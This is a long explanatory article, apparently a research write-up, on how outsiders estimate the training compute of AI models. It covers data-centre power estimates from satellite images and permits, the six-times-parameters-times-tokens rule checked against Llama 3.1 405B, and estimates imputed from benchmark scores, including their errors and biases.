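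Greenblatt later lowered his guess for Mythos to perhaps 5×10^26 FLOP. He started from Amazon's Rainier project, which had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025. At their 8-bit peak, those chips could perform about 1.7×10^27 FLOP a month. He assumed that Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30 percent utilization. His revised figure is less than half the other forecasters' estimate, though both calculations assume three months of 8-bit training.

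Some evidence suggests that a run of 10^27 FLOP was possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 200,000 H100s would have been about an eighth of its fleet. Epoch AI believes that Anthropic had significantly less. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, even in 16-bit arithmetic. At 2.1×10^25 FLOP each, those runs would total about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. This doesn't show that either company devoted that much compute to one model.

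Forecasting AI Futures points out that 10^27 FLOP is also roughly what Epoch AI's long-term trend predicts for that time. But a developer can be above or below the trend, and the newsletter found no reliable compute estimates for recent models that would show where Anthropic was.

Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list of models by estimated training compute in September 2026, so Epoch AI had no larger estimate for Mythos, Spud or any other closed model of 2026. Its data insights from mid-September to mid-November covered chip shipments, benchmark scores and AI use, but none estimated the training compute of a closed 2026 model.

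## Estimating a cluster's size from power, images and permits

The number of chips is usually the weakest input in a hardware estimate, but estimators can check it against a site's electricity supply. They use satellite images and public records to work out how much power the site's equipment can draw, then convert that figure into a number of chips.

### From megawatts to chips

For its database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI used this relation:

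power = chip power × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for a single chip, which is 700 W for an H100. Server overhead covers the other components around the chip, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Epoch AI set it at 1.82, based on the specifications of Nvidia's standard H100 server. Facility overhead is the building's total power divided by its IT power, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. It averaged 1.14 in specialised AI data centres in 2023 and was about 1.08 for an efficient facility in 2025. Solving for the number of chips gives:

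number of chips = power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × facility overhead)

A building that draws 100 MW in total would therefore hold 100,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.08), or about 73,000 H100s.

The newer database of AI data centres, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses higher overheads. It adds 14 percent for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings each H100 to about 1,453 W of IT power. Its facility overhead is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These values are higher partly because they describe peak capacity, and cooling needs the most power on hot days. With these overheads, the same 100 MW building holds only 49,000 to 57,000 H100s. If the 100 MW is IT power alone, it holds about 69,000. News reports often give a figure in megawatts without specifying whether it covers IT power or the whole facility.

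The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB200, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, needs 2,090 W of IT power and has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. So 100 MW of IT power can run either 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to about 121,000 H100s. Assuming the wrong chip can therefore put the estimate of computing power off by a factor of about 1.8, even if the power figure is exactly right.

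One of Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows an error of this size. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the site used only one type of Huawei chip, but now assumed a mix of four types, including a slower Nvidia chip.

When nobody has disclosed which chips a data centre uses, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which companies own which chips, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Google data centre that opened in early 2026 has a mixture of the two latest TPU generations. Even a disclosed number can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module containing two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean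 the smaller number.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, but sometimes it has to search for the building. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

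Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are too coarse to show equipment clearly, but they are taken often enough to show roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.

Cooling equipment can be used to estimate a site's power because nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. It multiplies that capacity by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity, then divides by a small overhead factor, for the heat from lighting and power supplies, to estimate the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit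 listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few sites allow such a precise check. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using those same figures, so the model would probably be less accurate at new sites. Its estimates can also be far off if someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

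Permits can reveal a site's planned size before there is anything to photograph. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, so the total can indicate peak power. However, the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than that, so estimates based on their generators would be too low. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The main weakness of permits is that plans change. Some local governments also don't put permits online.

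Utilities and grid operators publish data on electricity demand. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centres. Such records show how much grid power a customer has requested, but a site may also generate its own. For Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

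Company statements are most useful when they give the type and number of chips. An estimator can then calculate the computing capacity directly and check the cooling model against the chips' power draw. Epoch AI considers power estimates based on chip counts more trustworthy than those based on cooling, but harder to obtain.

The best estimates combine several of these sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of the IT power estimates in its database to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size, combined with assuming the wrong generation of chips, could put the estimate of computing power off by a factor of about 2.5.

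Other researchers can check the formulas more easily than the interpretation of the images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that Epoch AI's public methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model of data centres but sells it privately.

### Colossus 2

In September 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW of IT power, which made it the largest AI data centre in its database. Its owner is SpaceXAI, the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The estimate rests mainly on SpaceX's filings for its stock-market listing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, these describe three stages:

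| Stage | Chips | "Compute power" |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200s | about 210 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s (a newer version) | 220 MW |
| Expansion | at least 220,000 more GB300s | over 400 MW |

Epoch AI had to work out what SpaceX meant by "compute power". The figure for the first cluster comes to about 1,909 W per chip, which is closer to the 1,833 W that a GB200 and its share of the server need than to the 2,090 W for all IT equipment, and far below what the whole building would need. Epoch AI therefore took the figures to mean server power, added them up to about 830 MW, and multiplied by 1.14 to get 946 MW. The 440,000 chips equal about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based only on the 946 MW could range from 650,000 H100-equivalents, if all the chips were H100s, to 1.15 million, if they were all GB200s.

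The physical evidence gives slightly lower figures. Epoch AI calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough electricity for about 900 MW. A later passage in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, says that Colossus 1 and 2 together provide about 1.0 GW of compute power. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300 MW, which leaves about 700 MW of server power for Colossus 2, or 800 MW of IT power. SpaceX may have rounded the total or left out part of the expansion. These figures are all within a factor of 1.4 of one another, and 946 MW is the highest.

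Colossus 2 was still estimated at 946 MW in early November, but it was no longer the largest site by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW. New Carlisle has less computing power than Colossus 2, about 818,000 H100-equivalents, because its chips perform fewer operations per watt. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW and 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027.

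Colossus 1 is a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with a customer's figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW and about 230,000 GPUs. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it reported more than 300 MW and more than 220,000 GPUs. The match is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence that the satellite method works, because Epoch AI's chip count came largely from Elon Musk's posts.

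### Why a cluster sets only a ceiling

If one developer used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 6.8×10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This figure shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the training compute for SpaceXAI's next model, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes coding software. The terms of such arrangements are often secret. Even a developer with a site to itself doesn't use all of it for training. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which includes much more than final training runs.

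Capacity also arrives in stages. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025, twice as many by April 2026 and four times as many by June. A training run there between November and January could have used at most a quarter of the June capacity. Capacity can also fall. In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 MW while the owner was replacing cooling equipment, then restored the estimate in November.

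A site does not always correspond to one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and have the same hardware owner or operator. These buildings may not share a network, and without one a single training run could not easily use them all. Developers can also link distant sites for one run, as Google did to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. The run can then use up to the combined capacity of the linked sites.

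An upper limit on a site's capacity can still rule out some training runs. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents. No site on Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites had that many until Colossus 1 reached 200,000 in February 2025. Anyone claiming that a developer completed such a run in 2024 would have to explain which sites it linked or why the run took longer. This test rules out very little for 2026, because the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and the largest sites now have about a million H100-equivalents each.

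### How much of the world the databases cover

A list of known sites can rule out a training run only if no large site is missing. The dataset of more than 500 machines behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's newer database focuses on very large sites. At its launch in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of global AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

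The latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total either, so Epoch AI has to compare its sites with its own estimate of how many AI chips manufacturers have sold.

The missing capacity is probably concentrated in smaller sites. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Frontier training runs depend more on the largest sites, which are more likely to attract news coverage. The database is less complete outside the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites there to make it more balanced. One of them is Huawei's site in Horinger, China, which Epoch AI estimates has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

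## Estimating compute from model size and training data

A data centre's size limits what its owner could have trained there. A model's size and training data give the compute of the run itself, and the estimator doesn't need to know which chips did the work or what else they were doing. The rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

### Where the six comes from

OpenAI's count for GPT-3 allowed 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass, then tripled that to include the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the training software makes two calculations for every weight (a parameter by which the model multiplies an input). It calculates how the error would change if the weight were slightly different, which it needs to correct the weight, and how the error would change if the input were slightly different, which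 it needs to work out the corrections in the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study, set out this count, and estimators have used it since.

A token counts each time the model is trained on it. If a developer trains on the same dataset twice, an outsider who knows only the dataset's size will estimate half the true compute.

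Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which form a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The model only looks these up, so they need almost no arithmetic, and including them can inflate the estimate for a small model. For the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. Applying the rule to all 210 million parameters gives 9.5×10^18, over a third too much, mainly because 62 million of them are embeddings. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the embedding table is usually too small to matter.

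The rule uses active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The weights in the other experts add no compute for that token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so using the total in the rule would overstate its compute by a factor of 23.

### Long inputs

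The rule understates the total when a model trains on very long inputs. In the attention operation, the model compares each token with the tokens before it, and the work grows with the length of the input even though the number of parameters stays the same. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for writing code, derives the extra cost per token as:

attention FLOP per token = 6 × input length × width × layers

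Width here means how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Kaplan and colleagues reached the same result and concluded that the extra compute is small when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the input length.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta pretrained it mostly on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, where attention adds 4 percent to the rule's total. Meta later lengthened the inputs to about 128,000 tokens, where attention adds 67 percent. If 5 percent of all tokens came in inputs of that length, the whole run would need only about 3 percent more compute. Long inputs increase compute by a larger percentage in smaller models because they are narrower. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, attention at 128,000 tokens would take more than twice as much compute as everything else.

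### A test on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published both its size and its chip time. It also isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so all 405 billion parameters are active. (Meta chose the simpler design to make training more stable.) With 15.6 trillion training tokens, the rule gives:

6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 = 3.8×10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the same figure. That is weak confirmation, since Meta probably used the same rule.

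The chip time is a better check. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's 16-bit peak:

- 30.84×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989×10^12 FLOP/s = 1.10×10^26 FLOP at peak speed
- 3.8×10^25 ÷ 1.10×10^26 = 0.35

The two methods therefore agree if Meta's chips ran at about 35 percent utilization, which is normal for a large run. Someone with only the chip-hours who assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated 4.4×10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent more than the rule gives.

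Meta measured utilization of 38 to 43 percent. Part of the gap comes from attention. Nvidia counts 2.17×10^16 FLOP for each 8,192-token input to this model, 9 percent more than the rule gives, apparently because it includes comparisons with later tokens that the model doesn't use. With Nvidia's count, the chip-hours imply 38 percent utilization, the bottom of Meta's range. Lost time could explain the rest. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone, and utilization measured while the chips are working excludes the hours they spend waiting for a restart.

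### When both inputs are guesses

For closed models, outsiders have to guess both numbers in the multiplication. A model's price and the speed at which it produces text give clues to how many active parameters it has, because a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper and faster to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, probably an order of magnitude fewer than GPT-4.

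Outsiders can't infer the amount of training data from the finished product or from the model's size. Meta calculated that the best use of 3.8×10^25 FLOP was a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B was close to this. But Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than the optimum from this kind of calculation, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter version had about 1,900.

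GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has no single parameter count because it consists of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, with smaller versions of both models for users who reach their usage limits. Estimates of GPT-5's training compute make most sense for the reasoning model together with its base model.

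Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of GPT-5's training compute has a median of about 5×10^25 FLOP, and the total is probably below 10^26. The estimate combines a range of active parameter counts with 30 to 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data, by analogy with the open-weight models Llama 4 and Qwen3. It then adds reinforcement learning compute equal to 10 to 200 percent of pretraining compute. The table shows how these inputs combine, though its parameter counts and all its middle values are illustrative.

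| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 150 billion | 250 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 35 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 0.9×10^25 FLOP | 3.2×10^25 FLOP | 6×10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | 10 percent | 60 percent | 200 percent |
| Total | 1×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^25 FLOP | 1.8×10^26 FLOP |

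The high total is 18 times the low one. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the plausible range is narrower. With the middle values for parameters and tokens, the total would pass 10^26 FLOP only if reinforcement learning used more than twice as much compute as pretraining.

The token range looks too narrow, though. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in the same week as GPT-5 and said that training it took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 3.0×10^24 FLOP. Dividing by six times the 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 98 trillion tokens, or twice as many if OpenAI trained in 8-bit. Some of those hours probably went to reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models often run at lower utilization, but the estimate is still 49 trillion tokens at 20 percent utilization in 16-bit.

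Such a small model needs less compute per token, so a developer can train it on an unusually large amount of data. This therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 had as much, but it does make it hard to treat 30 to 40 trillion tokens as a firm range for OpenAI. If GPT-5 was trained on 100 trillion tokens, its total compute would be 1.4×10^26 FLOP, using the middle values for the other inputs.

### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

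Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Each previous generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before it.

The comparison holds only if GPT-4.5 was a very large run, and Epoch AI gives conflicting figures for its size. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, apparently inferred from benchmark scores, while its GPT-5 estimate assumes that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26. If 6.4×10^25 is right, the two models are too close to rank. The hardware evidence supports the larger figure. Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and run length give 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, a total of 6.4×10^25 would mean utilization of only 21 percent.

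Epoch AI's next premise is that OpenAI no longer needed such a large base model. The training methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls this factor of ten a rough illustration based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. But the claim that these methods reduce the pretraining compute needed is well supported, since GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding.

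Training a model with a smaller base could still have taken as much compute, because OpenAI could have used the compute it saved for more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time to do this. Reinforcement learning on that scale needs many experiments, carefully made training data, and environments (simulated tasks in which the model practises), all of which take time. Larger models make the experiments slower and more expensive.

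OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been better than its own at coding and some people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You adds that OpenAI was short of chips. He estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and says that a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the next step in the old pattern, would have taken at least 200,000 of them. The shortage explains why GPT-5 wasn't a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but not why it would be smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained with fewer chips. The article isn't independent support for Epoch AI's argument, since its author also copy-edited Epoch AI's piece.

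The weakest premise is that OpenAI couldn't scale up reinforcement learning enough to close the gap. Epoch AI argues that this is hard in general, but gives no direct evidence of how much OpenAI did. It also cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute equal to 1 percent of pretraining compute in September 2024 would reach 100 percent by May 2025 and about 300 percent by July. With the middle values for GPT-5's base model, 300 percent would bring GPT-5's total training compute to about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, slightly above the low end of the hardware range for GPT-4.5.

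Growth that fast may not have lasted, and Epoch AI expected it to run into limits within about a year. But xAI seems to have used a large share of Grok 4's chip time for reinforcement learning, and it released the model a month before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI's conclusion is still more likely than not to be correct, mainly because the hardware range for GPT-4.5 extends so far above 10^26 FLOP. The conclusion would be much less secure if GPT-5's base model was trained on 100 trillion tokens.

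Little has come out since then to settle the question. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would become too expensive to keep growing faster than everything else and OpenAI's new data centres would open. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction can't be tested without a compute estimate for it. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the online guesses of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos and Spud are right, and most of that went into pretraining, developers reached that scale about a year earlier than he expected.

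## Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a closed model's training compute from its test scores, so it works even when outsiders know nothing about the model's chips, size or training data. Epoch AI used this method for several of its best-known estimates for closed models, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### From a score to a number of FLOP

Epoch AI collects the benchmark scores of models with known training compute, such as the Llama 3 family. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. The curve flattens at the bottom, where scores are near chance, and at the top, where few questions are left to get right. Epoch AI then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Each benchmark gives one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median. If it knows something about the developer's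 hardware, it can adjust the result.

The simplest curve of this kind is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log10 C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the logarithm of the compute at which models score 50 percent, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Solving for compute gives:

log10 C = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Take an illustrative test with k = 1.5 and a midpoint of 10^25 FLOP, so m = 25. If a closed model scores 65 percent, then ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) is 0.62, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.41. The implied compute is 10^25.41, or about 2.6×10^25 FLOP. Other scores on the same test give:

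| Score | Implied compute |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.0×10^25 FLOP |
| 65 percent | 2.6×10^25 FLOP |
| 67 percent | 3.0×10^25 FLOP |
| 95 percent | 9.2×10^26 FLOP |
| 97 percent | 2.1×10^27 FLOP |

Increasing the benchmark score from 65 to 67 percent raises the compute estimate by about 15 percent, while increasing it from 95 to 97 percent more than doubles the estimate. On a 200-question test, two percentage points is four questions.

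Real test scores rise more slowly with compute than this illustrative one, so they give less precise compute estimates. The illustrative score rises by about 36 points per tenfold increase in compute around the midpoint. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found a rise of about 12 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 17 on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. At 12 points per tenfold increase, a score error of less than four points changes the compute estimate by a factor of two. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, so their scores are almost useless for estimating compute.

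### Epoch AI's check

To see how well the method works, Epoch AI held out models with known compute, fitted the curves without them, and estimated their compute from their scores. It held out four models one at a time, then the whole Llama 3 family together:

| Held out | True compute | Estimated compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
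| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is good for a method that needs only test scores. However, the published results cover only six models, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B nearly doubled when Epoch AI also left out the smaller models in its family. The method also underestimated the difference in compute between the 405B and 70B models, giving a ratio of 2.3 when the actual ratio was six.

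All six models have downloadable weights. Epoch AI couldn't include the closed models it most wanted to estimate, because nobody outside the companies knows their true compute.

### The closed models that depend on it

Seven figures in Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs seem to come from benchmark scores alone:

| Model | Imputed compute |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |
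| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| GLM-4-Plus (from Z.ai) | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 FLOP |

The largest figure in the table is four times the smallest, and a single estimate can be off by a factor of five, so the table is a poor guide to which of these models took more compute. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with evidence about hardware. Its figure of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 also depends partly on imputation, because it starts from a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumes that Anthropic scaled up from there.

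Outside evidence gives some support to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure of 3.6×10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure is well within that range.

The imputed figure for GPT-4.5 looks too low compared with the hardware evidence. GPT-4.5 probably took more compute than any model in the published check, so the curves had to extend beyond the data that supported them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives an even less plausible figure of about 4×10^27 FLOP, 62 times the imputed one. For large closed models, the paper relies on estimates of size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai. At the top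 of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and run length, 100,000 H100s running for 165 days would perform only 2.8×10^27 FLOP, even at their full 8-bit peak.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI used a rougher version of the same reasoning. People preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Because OpenAI and Google also had more chips, Epoch AI concluded that Sora and Veo 2 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, but it gave no specific figures.

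### Differences in efficiency

Imputation estimates how much compute the reference models' developers would have needed to reach a given score. If a closed developer can reach the same score with half the compute, the estimate will be twice the true figure. This may explain why the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 open models from 21 families. Within a family, general capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but each family had its own line. An outsider can measure a closed model's capability but doesn't know which line to use to estimate its compute.

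Taking the median compute estimate across many benchmarks mainly removes errors specific to one test. It does little to correct the overestimate for developers who train more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues found that a single measure of general capability explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, so a more efficient developer's models will tend to score higher on most tests, and the median estimate will also be too high.

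Mertens and colleagues measured how much efficiency varies, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their test was MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a curve like the one above, with extra terms for the release period and the developer, and found that k was about 0.79. They could then convert any remaining advantage in a model's score into a compute factor:

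compute factor = 10^(advantage ÷ 0.79)

The advantage is measured in the same units as ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, a single curve relating scores to compute would misestimate compute by a factor of more than six for about a fifth of models.

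Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 is much smaller, partly because Epoch AI used several benchmarks and only reference models at least as efficient as Llama 3. Mertens and colleagues' data also included many small or specialised models. Epoch AI's figure is probably the better guide for general-purpose models from 2024, though it could easily be too low because it comes from a check on only six models.

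Efficiency also improves over time, so a curve fitted to older models gives estimates that are too high for newer ones. Epoch AI left Gemini 2.0 Pro without an estimate for this reason. The problem would have been even worse for GPT-5, because imputation could have placed its training compute above GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less.

### Preparation for the test

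A model can also score higher than expected for its compute because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. In the crudest case, the training data includes the test questions and answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied subtler preparation that they don't regard as cheating, such as adding question-and-answer text to the training data or choosing data according to its effect on benchmark scores.

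Researchers compared 56 open models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on practice questions, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

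Memorised answers don't seem to explain the original gap. On two other tests, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently been trained more on that format.

On the illustrative curve, an extra 7 points would make a model that would otherwise score 50 percent appear to have used 1.5 times as much compute as it did. An extra 19 points would make it appear to have used 3.4 times as much. Outsiders can seldom apply the researchers' correction to closed models, because it involves further training.

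There is less evidence that leaked questions are distorting scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. Those models did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.15). Developers can also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI says that relying only on developers' own reports could bias its measure of capability, and the same bias would make imputed compute too high.

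### Reasoning models

The method also assumes that models don't gain much from extra computation when they answer. Reasoning models do, and the computation they use to think before answering isn't part of training compute.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 shows how large the error could be. On hard science questions, o1 scored 29 points higher with almost the same training compute. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap would imply that o1 used about 260 times as much. If GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the imputed figure for o1 would be about 10^28 FLOP.

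Epoch AI therefore didn't use the method for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its list, Epoch says only that these models probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, since each likely has a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mertens and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis.

Analysts could fit separate curves to open-weight reasoning models with known compute. But the same model can get different scores depending on how much reasoning it does before answering, so every model would need a comparable limit on reasoning. Developers also divide training compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a FLOP of one may not raise scores as much as a FLOP of the other.

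### Circular reasoning

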